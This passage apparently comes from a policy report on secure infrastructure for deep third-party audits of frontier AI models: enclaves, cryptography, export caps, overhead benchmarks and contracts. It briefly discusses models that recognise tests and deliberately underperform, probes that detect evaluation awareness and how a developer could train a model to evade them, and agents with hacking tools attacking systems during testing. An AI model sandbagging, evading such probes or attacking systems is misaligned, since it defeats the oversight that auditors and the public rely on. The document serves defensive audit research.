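| Trusted execution environment | Weights and some of the code | Test questions and answers | Setup and code review, plus a modest slowdown |
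| Multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption | Weights, in some versions | Test questions and answers | Thousands of times more computing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights | Nothing | Minutes or more of computing per proof |

Developers can add filters, noise and egress limits to any of these.

### A fixed list of operations

The chemistry test might need only four operations: train the model on a file of examples, query the modified model, return a probe's score for each token, and delete the modified model. The developer's software rejects every other request.

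The model runs at its normal speed, and the technique already works at scale, as in OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. For activations, the closest precedent is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic service that has let outside researchers read and change the internals of Llama 3.1 405B on its machines. Anyone can download that model, so the service did not need to keep the weights secret, but it shows that remote work on activations is practical with a very large model.

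The main drawback is that a list can only include experiments that someone thought of in advance, so an auditor who invents a new way to analyse activations has to ask the developer to add it. The developer can also read the auditor's training data, questions and results, and the auditor has to take the developer's word for which model produced the results.

### A supervised room

With a supervised room, the auditor works at the developer's offices on a computer with no internet connection, and staff check anything the auditor takes out. American courts use a similar arrangement in software patent cases, where the other side's expert may read secret source code on an isolated computer and print only a limited number of pages. Charnock and colleagues point out that document rooms, escorts and staff screening are routine in other industries.

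On-site access suits exploratory research because the auditor can search activations that are too large to export safely and can write new analyses on the spot. METR has already worked in OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices, but there is no public record of it using fine-tuning or activations there.

The room costs more in staff time than in computing. Four weeks of full-time supervision by one employee earning $600,000 a year would alone cost about $46,000. The room also doesn't stop auditors from remembering what they see.

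### Filters, noise and egress limits

A filter on results works best when the two sides agree on a narrow format. If the chemistry test may export only one score from 0 to 100 for each of 2,000 questions, the results fit in two kilobytes and leave little room to smuggle out other data. A filter that searches free text for secrets is much weaker, because someone can disguise a secret as ordinary words. An egress limit is a useful backstop because it works for any format.

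Suppose the developer adds noise to the probe scores it exports, giving each one a random error of about 0.1. Anyone trying to work out weights from the scores now has values that are wrong in the first decimal place. An auditor who averages 10,000 scores is hardly affected, because the errors mostly cancel and the average is off by only about 0.001.

An attacker could likewise average out the noise by sending the same request 10,000 times. The developer can prevent this by returning the same noisy answer each time, although slightly different requests might still get around the rule. Noise also interferes with tests that depend on small differences between single inputs, such as using gradients to search for a prompt that breaks the model.

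### How a trusted execution environment works

Normally, whoever runs a computer can read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The sealed area can include recent NVIDIA GPUs, so large models can run inside it.

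The owner of a secret also needs to know what software is running in the enclave before sending the secret in. The hardware provides this through attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
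2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes.
3. The user sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The user compares the hashes with those of the software that both sides approved, and sends the secret only if they match.

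Attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless. An enclave running a program that leaks the weights would still produce a valid report. Both sides therefore have to inspect the code or find another way to limit what it can do.

They also have to trust the hardware. Trask and colleagues explain that the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. Physical attacks remain a risk. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machine extracted signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The protection is therefore weakest against whoever hosts the machine.

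### From a five-row test to Gemini

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI to run the first test of GPU enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The test used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's secret questions. The model ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. OpenMined's software, PySyft, let each side inspect and approve the code before it ran.

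OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test that took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run. Everyone could see the model's architecture. The report acknowledges that the test did not achieve its central goal, because neither organisation had a real secret at stake.

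In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still thought such techniques needed "significant efficiency improvements" before they would be viable for frontier models. Google DeepMind announced a more realistic pilot that August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the aim to keeping an exam paper from a student. The evaluators could not see the weights of Google's model, and Google could not see the questions.

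The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model that Google had not published for download. Two evaluators tested it separately:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them.
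- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The pilot showed that a developer and an auditor with real secrets can complete a test this way. The test involved only asking questions, not fine-tuning or reading activations. Trask and colleagues published no scores or running times. The slowdown they cite, less than 5%, is a 2023 figure from NVIDIA, not a result from the pilot.

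Two compromises weakened the protection for the evaluators. PySyft's makers have a tool that lets a party hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google's software relied on too many of its own functions for this check to cover everything, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, even though they were using the enclave to keep secrets from it.

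Other organisations are using similar technology. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that hospitals can now have medical AI models tested on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had built a system with Apple, Intel and NVIDIA to handle private requests from Apple's users. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft. These projects suggest that enclaves are mature enough for running models, but they provide little evidence about training models in them.

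### How much enclaves slow a model down

An enclave hardly slows the arithmetic. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips, so its size depends on how often the chips communicate and how well the software is set up.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot. *SpliTEE* tested an enclave without a GPU.

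| Job | Model size | Date | Effect of the enclave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering, one H100 | 7 billion and 30 billion weights | 2026 | 15–17% less text per second; replies take 21–30% longer | Wang and colleagues |
| Answering, four or eight B200s | 229 billion | June 2026 | About 1.5–3% less text per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering, eight B200s, short replies | 397 billion | June 2026 | 2–11% less text per second | Asad and Grunseid |
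| Training, eight B200s | 41 billion and 43 billion | June 2026 | 11–13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training with 8-bit numbers, eight B200s | 41 billion | June 2026 | 24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering, processor only | 3 billion | 2026 | About 14 times slower than an unprotected GPU | *SpliTEE* |

Most of the slowdown in the last row comes from not using a GPU. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that even without protection, a CPU was 13 times slower than a GPU.

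Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, and they got their low figures with carefully tuned software. With standard software, the slowdown could reach 30–40%. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of 4–8% on an H100, so the slowdown when running a model on one machine is probably between a few per cent and 20% for a reasonably competent setup.

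Older training figures were far worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2-XL on four GPUs took almost 42 times as long with encryption, or three times as long after optimization. NVIDIA had not yet released its software for protecting several GPUs together, so the researchers imitated it with their own. A developer that cites this result to refuse fine-tuning in an enclave is relying on an outdated estimate, because measurements on real hardware have since replaced it.

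Training across several machines is still a gap, because the B200's protection blocks the usual fast path between a GPU and the network, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. Newer hardware may avoid the problem for all but the largest jobs. NVIDIA advertises protection across a whole rack of its Vera Rubin system, which VentureBeat describes as the first platform to encrypt every link among a rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The rack's GPUs have about 20 terabytes of memory in total, more than the 16 terabytes needed to update every weight of the example model.

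### One fine-tuning job in an enclave

Suppose the chemistry auditor wants to keep the 2,000 training questions secret from the developer. The job could run like this:

1. **Both sides approve the code.** The developer supplies the training software, and the auditor supplies the program that marks the answers. Each can first give the other a mock version, such as a fake model that accepts the same commands, so that they can fix bugs without exposing anything. The approved code also specifies what may leave.
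2. **The hardware attests to the code.** One side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege. Each side then requests a signed report and checks the hashes.
3. **The weights and questions enter encrypted.** The report contains a key for sending data to that particular enclave. The developer uses it to send the weights, and the auditor uses it to send the training questions and a separate set of test questions.
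4. **The training runs.** The software trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. It puts the test questions to the model before and after training, and the auditor's program marks the answers.
5. **Only the agreed results leave.** These might be the two scores and the refusal rates. If the answers stay inside, nobody outside ever holds the dangerous instructions that the modified model may have written, but the auditor can't check the marking by hand.
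6. **The enclave shuts down.** The processor destroys the memory key, and the modified model becomes unreadable. This works only if the approved code never saved a copy elsewhere, which both sides can check in step 1.

The rule in step 5 has to cover the added weights as well as the original ones. A billion added weights of two bytes each take up two gigabytes, so an egress limit designed only to stop a terabyte from leaving might let them through. The added weights are useless without the original model, but someone with both could recreate the dangerous version.

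A 13% slowdown would add little to the computing cost, raising the chemistry test from about $8 to about $9. A machine with eight B200 GPUs has nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so it could hold the example model's weights and leave over 400 gigabytes for training the added weights. That may be enough, but the largest model in Asad and Grunseid's training tests was about a twenty-third the size of the example model.

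| Step | What people have shown | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the code | Gemini pilot | A check that covers all the developer's code |
| Attest to it | Gemini pilot | Verification that doesn't depend on the developer |
| Send in secret weights and questions | Gemini pilot, on one GPU | A frontier model that needs many GPUs |
| Train | Models of 41 billion and 43 billion weights, in speed tests by one company | A closed model trained on an auditor's secret data |
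| Release only agreed results | Gemini pilot | Results from a fine-tuned model |
| Destroy the modified model | The Gemini pilot's design shuts the enclave down after the test | A test with a modified model to destroy |

The complete job is therefore still a proposal, although most of its parts exist. The hardest part may be coordinating people. Trask and colleagues concluded that legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing does, and Charnock and colleagues noted that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

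Secrecy also has a drawback for the developer. In the Gemini pilot, Google could not see the questions or the answers. If an auditor tested a dangerous modified model on those terms, the developer couldn't notice an intruder using it to plan an attack. Agreeing to release only scores would reduce this danger, because an intruder would not see the model's answers.

### Computing on data that nobody sees in full

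Two older branches of cryptography can hide data without relying on a special chip. Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into pieces and gives them to different computers. In the three-weight model from the beginning, the request was the number 2 and the first weight was 3. An auditor could split the 2 into 9 and −7 and send one piece to each of two servers. Each server multiplies its piece by 3, and the results, 27 and −21, add up to the correct activation, 6, without either server seeing the 2. Real systems choose the pieces at random from an enormous range, so that one piece alone reveals nothing.

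Multiplying by a known weight is easy, but the servers have to exchange extra messages when the weight is secret too. Steps that compare numbers, which language models use constantly, are also slow. The scheme stops protecting the secrets if the servers combine their pieces. In an audit, the developer could run one server and the auditor the other, since neither wants to reveal its secrets to the other.

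A system's name doesn't show what the system hides. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs this kind of computation 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best previous GPU system, but it hides the user's prompts and normally treats the weights as public. That makes it a poor fit for a developer whose main fear is losing the weights.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one computer. The auditor encrypts the questions, the developer runs the model on them without decrypting them, and the auditor decrypts the answers. In a toy version, the auditor hides an input of 2 by multiplying it by a secret number, 11, and sends 22. The developer multiplies 22 by the model's weight, 3, and returns 66, which the auditor divides by 11 to get 6. This code is easy to break, but real schemes also allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers and are very hard to break.

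This approach slows computation. *MOAI* (2026) reports an average of 2.36 minutes on a GPU to process each text of up to 128 tokens with BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights. The texts were processed in a batch of 256, which took about ten hours in total. The example model is roughly 9,000 times as large as BERT.

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems of both kinds. The largest model any of them had run had 13 billion weights. Das and colleagues projected that a 70-billion-weight model would need minutes to hours for each token. Even at one minute per token, producing 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens one after another would take 19 years.

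The projection is uncertain because papers in this field make such different assumptions that Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems. But the gap is so large that the uncertainty hardly matters for an audit today. Their review also covers only running a model, and training one takes even more arithmetic. A developer that offers an auditor deep access "once homomorphic encryption is ready" is in effect refusing it.

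### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a secret model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it can supply a short proof that the committed weights produce that answer to the auditor's question. Checking the proof is quick and reveals nothing else about the weights. The developer still runs the model and therefore sees the question.

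Making the proof is slow. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that proving one run of a 13-billion-weight model took just under 15 minutes. Proofs about training are less advanced. In the same year, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights. Faster systems may exist by now, but they would need to be several orders of magnitude faster to prove a fine-tuning job on a frontier model.

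Proofs of answers could be useful sooner, because an auditor doesn't need one for every answer. Suppose the developer secretly used a weaker model for a tenth of its 10,000 answers. If the auditor received all the answers, then chose 20 at random and asked for proofs, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one from the weaker model. At 15 minutes each, the 20 proofs would take five hours.

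### What the cryptography adds

Simple hosting is enough to keep the weights from an auditor. Enclaves and cryptography offer an auditor or developer three other benefits, each of which justifies using them in some audits.

The first is **secrecy for the auditor's tests**. A developer that sees the questions may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the next model's score. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. An auditor with simple hosting can ask the developer not to keep the questions, or can write new ones for each audit. If an expert charges $50 per chemistry question, replacing 2,000 of them costs $100,000, so an enclave could pay for itself after a few audits. Secrecy matters even more for a government institute whose questions contain classified information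 about weapons, since it may be unable to send them to a company.

The second is **proof that the auditor tested the right model**. With simple hosting, a developer could connect the auditor to an older version or leave a safeguard switched on, and the auditor might not notice. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit in an enclave that signs the results together with hashes of the weights and the test code. Users could later check that their answers come from the same model. This would have helped UK AISI, which couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. But the audit's hash only identifies the model that the auditor tested, so the developer also has to run the product in enclaves or let someone inspect the machines that serve customers.

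The third is **protection when a third party owns the machines**. If a cloud company hosts the audit, an enclave can hide the weights and the questions from its staff. An enclave could also let a developer send its weights to a government's data centre without letting the government read them. But the hardware would then have to withstand someone with unlimited physical access, so the developer has good reason to prefer its own building or a neutral host.

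An auditor who doesn't need any of these can ask for simple hosting straight away. The chemistry auditor might be willing to show the developer the 2,000 questions and retire them afterwards. In that case, waiting for better enclaves, as a developer might want to, would delay the test to protect questions that the auditor doesn't need to keep secret.

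## Which reasons the infrastructure removes

Suppose that four weeks before the example model's release, an auditor wants to test whether training can bring out enough chemistry skill to help someone make a weapon, and whether the model recognises when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which would make a low chemistry score falsely reassuring.

### The request and the reply

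The auditor asks the developer to:

- provide the version it intends to release, with filters off, on the developer's own machines;
- train a copy of that version on 2,000 chemistry questions with answers, and put 2,000 different questions to the model before and after the training;
- let two researchers read activations from every layer while the model processes 10,000 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, half of them tests and half ordinary use, so that they can train a probe to tell the two apart;
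- let the researchers take away the scores, and delete the modified copy at the end of the 20-business-day audit.

The developer is likely to raise the first five of these objections. It may also have the sixth without mentioning it.

| Objection | Arrangement offered in reply |
|---|---|
| An intruder could steal the weights through the auditor's account | The researchers work on a separate analysis machine that receives activations but never holds the weights. Only 1 megabyte may leave during the whole audit |
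| The researchers would learn how the developer built the model | Only scores in an agreed format leave. The researchers sign a confidentiality agreement and don't audit a competitor for six months |
| The modified model could help someone make a weapon | It has no tools or internet connection, its answers stay on site, and the developer logs every question |
| A victim could sue the developer | Both sides record who checks the isolation and who can stop the test |
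| The engineers are too busy before a release | The auditor prepares everything on an earlier version and repeats only the final runs |
| A bad result could delay the release | Both sides agree in advance that the auditor may publish its conclusion |

Auditors have proposed similar arrangements before. Apollo Research suggested letting evaluators access the weights in a secure room, or run algorithms on a model's internals without being able to copy them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, sets out a fuller design in which enclaves protect the model, a standard interface gives auditors signals from inside it without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit limits what they can take away. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

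### What would leave the building

A probe is small because it is only a list of multipliers, one for each activation. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) makes one by taking the difference between the average activations from texts about tests and the average activations from ordinary use.

In a model with only two activations, the averages might be (4, 1) for tests and (1, 1) for ordinary use, so the probe is (3, 0). A new text with activations (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 9. A text with activations (1, 5) scores 3, so it looks less like a test.

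The example model has 10,000 activations per layer at two bytes each, so a finished probe for it takes up 20 kilobytes. The data needed to make the probe, one layer's activations for 10 million tokens, takes up 200 gigabytes, or 10 million times as much.

The auditor also doesn't know in advance which layer will work best. The 2025 paper used 480 probes, one for each combination of its model's 80 layers and six datasets. If the example model also had 80 layers, reading all of them would produce 16 terabytes of activations, 16 times the size of the weights.

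| Data | Size | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from 80 layers | 16 terabytes | Stays on the analysis machine |
| The model's weights | 1 terabyte | Stays on the machines running the model |
| Activations from one layer | 200 gigabytes | Stays on the analysis machine |
| A billion weights added by fine-tuning | 2 gigabytes | Stays with the model until deletion |
| 4,000 chemistry answers of 1,000 tokens each | 16 megabytes | The researchers read a sample on site |
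| 480 probes | 9.6 megabytes | Stays on the analysis machine |
| One finished probe | 20 kilobytes | Can leave if both sides agree |
| One probe score for each of 10,000 texts | 20 kilobytes | Leaves |
| Chemistry scores before and after training | 4 kilobytes | Leaves |

The results that have to leave the developer's premises total 24 kilobytes. An export cap of 1 megabyte leaves room for them, a written report and some charts, but stealing the compressed weights would take 125,000 times as much. Exporting one layer's activations would require raising the cap 200,000-fold, which would also leave enough room for the compressed weights, so the researchers should do their analysis on the premises.

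Auditors lose little by leaving the finished probe behind, since it doesn't work without the model's activations. But a developer that kept the probe could train its next model until the probe stopped detecting test awareness. Deleting the probe along with the modified model prevents this.

Remote work makes the cap harder to enforce, because the picture sent to the auditor's screen is data leaving the building. A remote desktop sending 1 megabit a second transfers 72 gigabytes over 20 eight-hour days, more than half the size of the compressed weights. Working in a supervised room avoids this problem. For auditors who can't travel, the developer could offer a text-only connection with its own cap.

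### What auditors lose when they can't explore

The developer could reduce its risk further by making the auditor choose one layer and one kind of probe in advance. Research on test awareness suggests that an auditor restricted in this way could easily miss what they were looking for.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts, using the activations at the last token of each prompt. In five of the six models studied, the probes worked best in the middle to late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were close to chance in the rest, so the paper also tried averaging the scores over every token. An auditor limited to the last token of a middle layer might have wrongly concluded that this model couldn't recognise tests.

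Such a change of method can greatly increase the amount of data. For an 80-layer version of the example model, the last-token activations for 32 prompts take up 51 megabytes. At 500 tokens per prompt, the activations for every token take up about 26 gigabytes. A researcher on site can switch from last-token to every-token activations in an afternoon, but one who has to export the data would need a new agreement.

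*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a single probe. It compares ten probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. The best probe had a median AUC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks when it read activations just before the model began its reasoning. Another probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark but did worse than guessing on another. An auditor who had tried it only on the first benchmark would have trusted it far too much.

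Approving each analysis separately would take up much of the audit. Reviewing 480 probes at ten minutes each would take the developer 80 hours, or two working weeks. The researchers can run any analysis on the analysis machine without approval, because the machine holds no weights and only the agreed results can leave it.

Exploring freely can produce false discoveries, though. If 480 useless probes each had a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, about 24 would pass. The researchers can guard against this by choosing a probe using only some of the texts, then testing it once on the rest. This also suits the developer, because only the results of that final test have to leave its premises.

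Auditors still lose some things under this arrangement. They can't go back to the activations if they have a better idea a month later, and other scientists can't check the analysis. The developer may also be able to read any private analysis tools the auditors bring.

Unexpected findings are harder to handle. Suppose the researchers notice a pattern linked to deception when the model answers harmless questions about its own training. The agreed format covers chemistry scores and test-awareness scores, but not this pattern. The agreement can let the researchers ask to export a new kind of result and require the developer to answer within, say, two business days. But the employee who checks the export for design secrets could also use that check to hold back bad news.

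*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the same trade-off for training data. An auditor who can only ask whether a particular item is in the data may be able to find copyright violations. This access is probably not enough for an open-ended search for harmful material, because the auditor has to know what to ask about.

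### The verdict on each reason

These verdicts compare the arrangement above with giving the auditor no deep access. The last column shows how they would change if the developer also ran the audit in an enclave to keep the auditor's questions secret.

| Reason for refusing | Hosting with restricted outputs | Effect of adding an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Largely removed | Helps mainly if someone else owns the machines |
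| Loss of design secrets | Reduced | Little change, because the auditor still sees the agreed results |
| Misuse of the modified model | Reduced | Can make it worse, because the developer can't see the questions |
| Harm by the model during the test | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Liability | Mostly unchanged | Signed records may help show what ran |
| Engineering work | Made worse at first | Adds more work |
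| Fear of findings | Unchanged | May make it worse, because results are harder to dispute |

The experts broadly agree that infrastructure can reduce the risk of theft. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves and environments that block exports, and Charnock and colleagues say that keeping the weights on the developer's servers reduces the risks of white-box access. The separate analysis machine addresses the main remaining worry about hosting, that an auditor's own program might read the weights. Even someone who reconstructed the weights from 16 terabytes of activations would still have to get them past the 1-megabyte cap.

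Protecting design secrets depends more on the kind of output researchers can export than on the amount, since a 1-megabyte cap has room for 12,500 copies of an 80-byte training secret. Letting researchers export only scores largely prevents secrets from leaving in the output, but they will still remember what they saw of the model's layers and activations. A developer that wants to hide these details too can show researchers only probe scores, but the researchers would then lose much of their freedom to explore.

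Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between the information one side needs and the information the other side wants to keep private. Infrastructure can remove the overlap if the auditor needs only a result calculated from the private information, such as a probe score, but not if the auditor needs the information itself.

For example, GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is less impressive if the training data included many similar drawings. The chemistry auditor likewise needs to know something about the training data to judge whether the model can solve new problems or has memorised the answers. The developer could search the data for the 2,000 test questions and return only the number of matches, but the search might miss reworded versions.

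The modified chemistry model is less dangerous because nobody can take it away and the developer deletes it. Hosting alone doesn't stop a malicious evaluator from using a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise. An evaluator could similarly ask the modified chemistry model for a weapon recipe and memorise the answer. Logging the questions and having two researchers present make this harder. The developer could also let only scores leave the infrastructure and show the researchers a small sample of answers, enough to check the marking.

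Hurel and colleagues rated tampering as a high risk when someone can fine-tune a model, but their table of safeguards has no row for it, though they recommend sandboxed fine-tuning under another heading. Tampering, as they define it, involves a lasting change that affects everyone who later uses the model. In the chemistry test, the auditor changes a copy that no customer will use, so that harm can occur only if the developer releases the wrong version. Comparing hashes before the release can catch that mistake.

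None of this stops an agent with hacking tools from attacking something during the test, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident. The chemistry model has no such tools, but the developer would have a much better reason to hesitate if the auditor wanted to measure hacking skill instead.

Infrastructure also does little about liability. Hurel and colleagues treat liability as a matter for contracts and suggest waivers and legal protection for testers acting in good faith. Good logs may help show who caused an accident, but this could hurt the developer as easily as help it. Hosting may even increase the developer's liability by making it responsible for the machines.

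Building the environment adds work at first. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical safeguard they list, while the auditor shares responsibility for most of the procedures and all the contract terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a single contact person to reduce the time spent on each audit.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the closest trial of the probe half of the request. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight GPUs in an enclave and read its activations with a tool from UK AISI. The enclave made the job 33–38% slower.

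That comparison leaves out a larger slowdown. Software for running models normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them all at once. The tool for reading activations doesn't work during a replay, so the processor has to send each instruction separately, and an enclave adds a small delay to each exchange. In tests on another model, a job took 2.168 seconds with the enclave and the tool, almost five times the 0.445 seconds it normally took. Most of the increase came from turning off the replay and would have occurred even without an enclave.

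Even a fivefold slowdown would add little to the cost of this audit. If the example model had to write all 10 million tokens itself, computing would cost about $42 at normal speed and $200 at a fifth of the speed. Staff time for the first audit could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a developer that objects to the slowdown is probably citing the wrong cost. McCann-Sayles and Verma work on the commercial platform that hosted the trial, but they published the individual timings. They say a better-designed tool could keep the replay for layers the auditor isn't reading. The trial did not include fine-tuning.

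A developer that fears bad findings gains nothing from safer hosting, and may prefer weaker evidence. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that companies may have an incentive to hide which version an auditor tested, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. A signed hash of the tested model makes this harder, and also prevents a developer from dismissing a bad result by claiming the auditor used the wrong version. Bucknall and colleagues add that secrecy about training data can help a company defend itself against copyright claims, so some developers may not want a reliable way to search that data.

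Developers can also present this fear as a security concern. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" under security risks, alongside leaks and misuse. An auditor told that a test is a security risk should therefore ask whether the developer is worried about theft or about what the public might learn.

Trask and colleagues argue that companies can't get a fully convincing endorsement while people suspect that the test questions leaked into training. A company that expects to do well might therefore accept an enclave to make its results more credible, but one that expects a bad score would have more reason to refuse.

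### Whether developers can trust the infrastructure

A developer might reply that the infrastructure itself gives attackers another way in. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns that enclaves have inherent security limits and are very difficult to use securely. It also says that the software for checking an enclave before sending it secrets isn't mature.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of the enclaves Meta built so it could run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The firm found 28 problems, even though Meta had far more engineers and money for this work than most auditors would. Eight were serious enough that attackers could have used them to get around the privacy protections. The review also shows that outside inspection can find such problems,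 and Trail of Bits explains how Meta fixed the most notable ones.

Frontier developers and their suppliers are nevertheless interested in enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with Irregular, explains how to run a model in one and includes a section on the security risks enclaves introduce. According to Irregular, a report by the research organisation RAND strongly recommends enclaves, when available, for models that need protection from the most capable attackers, including governments. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote that report, so these endorsements aren't entirely independent.

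How much this objection matters depends on who owns the machines. If the developer hosts the audit, an enclave mainly protects the auditor's questions, so the auditor has more to lose if the enclave fails. If the weights go to a government's data centre or a cloud company, a failure could expose the weights. In that case, the developer's distrust is a good reason to insist that the audit take place on its own premises, but not a good reason to refuse the audit.

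Some risk remains on the developer's own machines, because new software near the weights creates opportunities for mistakes. The developer can reduce that risk by running the first audit with an older model and no enclave, and by having an outside security firm try to break the separation between the two machines.

### How far experts think the safeguards suffice

Charnock and colleagues conclude that techniques from other industries can likely deal with the security risks and the staff burden, and that the benefits of wider access might outweigh any remaining risks and burden. They consider fine-tuning on an auditor's data unlikely to pose significant security risks, and see no need to wait for new technology. They place full access to activations in their experimental level, partly because the privacy tools still have to become more efficient and easier to use.

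But their paper doesn't require every auditor to wait for those tools. It says the experimental level may also suit a model with a large jump in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result. A pre-release test for weapons skills could meet either condition. The researchers are also requesting less than that level provides, since they don't need gradients and can't take any activations away.

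Hurel and colleagues are more cautious about how much the safeguards protect. In their matrix, they rate the risks without any safeguards, and they don't estimate how far safeguards would lower each rating. They want developers and auditors to collect data on which threats occur and which controls work. They still oppose blanket restrictions and argue for matching safeguards to the type of access.

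Apollo Research says white-box access is compatible with protecting intellectual property and security, but only if developers deliberately build the infrastructure for it. It leaves the technical details to the research community. It also proposes giving outside evaluators access equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Under that rule, a developer whose staff had already fine-tuned the example model and trained probes on it would have to justify refusing the auditor the same access.

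*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds broad academic agreement that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access with limited loss of security. It also notes that the auditing infrastructure now in place does less than it could. These are expert judgments about likely risks, and nobody has yet measured how often the safeguards fail in audits of closed frontier models.

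The experts' rankings also give developers conflicting guidance on which half of the request to accept first. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in an easier category than full access to activations, while Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest type of access overall. A developer worried mainly about design secrets could start with the chemistry test, since the auditor would need to see only questions, answers and scores. One worried mainly about creating a dangerous model could start with the probe, which requires no change to the weights.

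## Dealing with the reasons that remain

A developer can still refuse an auditor who has agreed to work on its machines, export only scores and delete the modified model. It may fear a lawsuit or a damaging report, or its engineers may have no time to help. A good contract can ease each of these problems, and in a few cases a regulator can order the developer to grant access.

### Dividing the risk of harm

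An auditor with $10 million in insurance can't credibly promise to cover a $200 million claim. Instead, the developer and the auditor can each take responsibility for the precautions they control. In the chemistry test, the developer runs the machines, so it would pay if it left them connected to the internet or forgot to delete the modified model. The auditor controls its staff and their logins, so it would pay, up to the limit of its insurance, if a researcher broke the rules. The developer would cover any loss above that limit.

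The developer could object that this leaves it with nearly all the risk of a very large claim, but it would face most of that risk even if its own staff ran the test.

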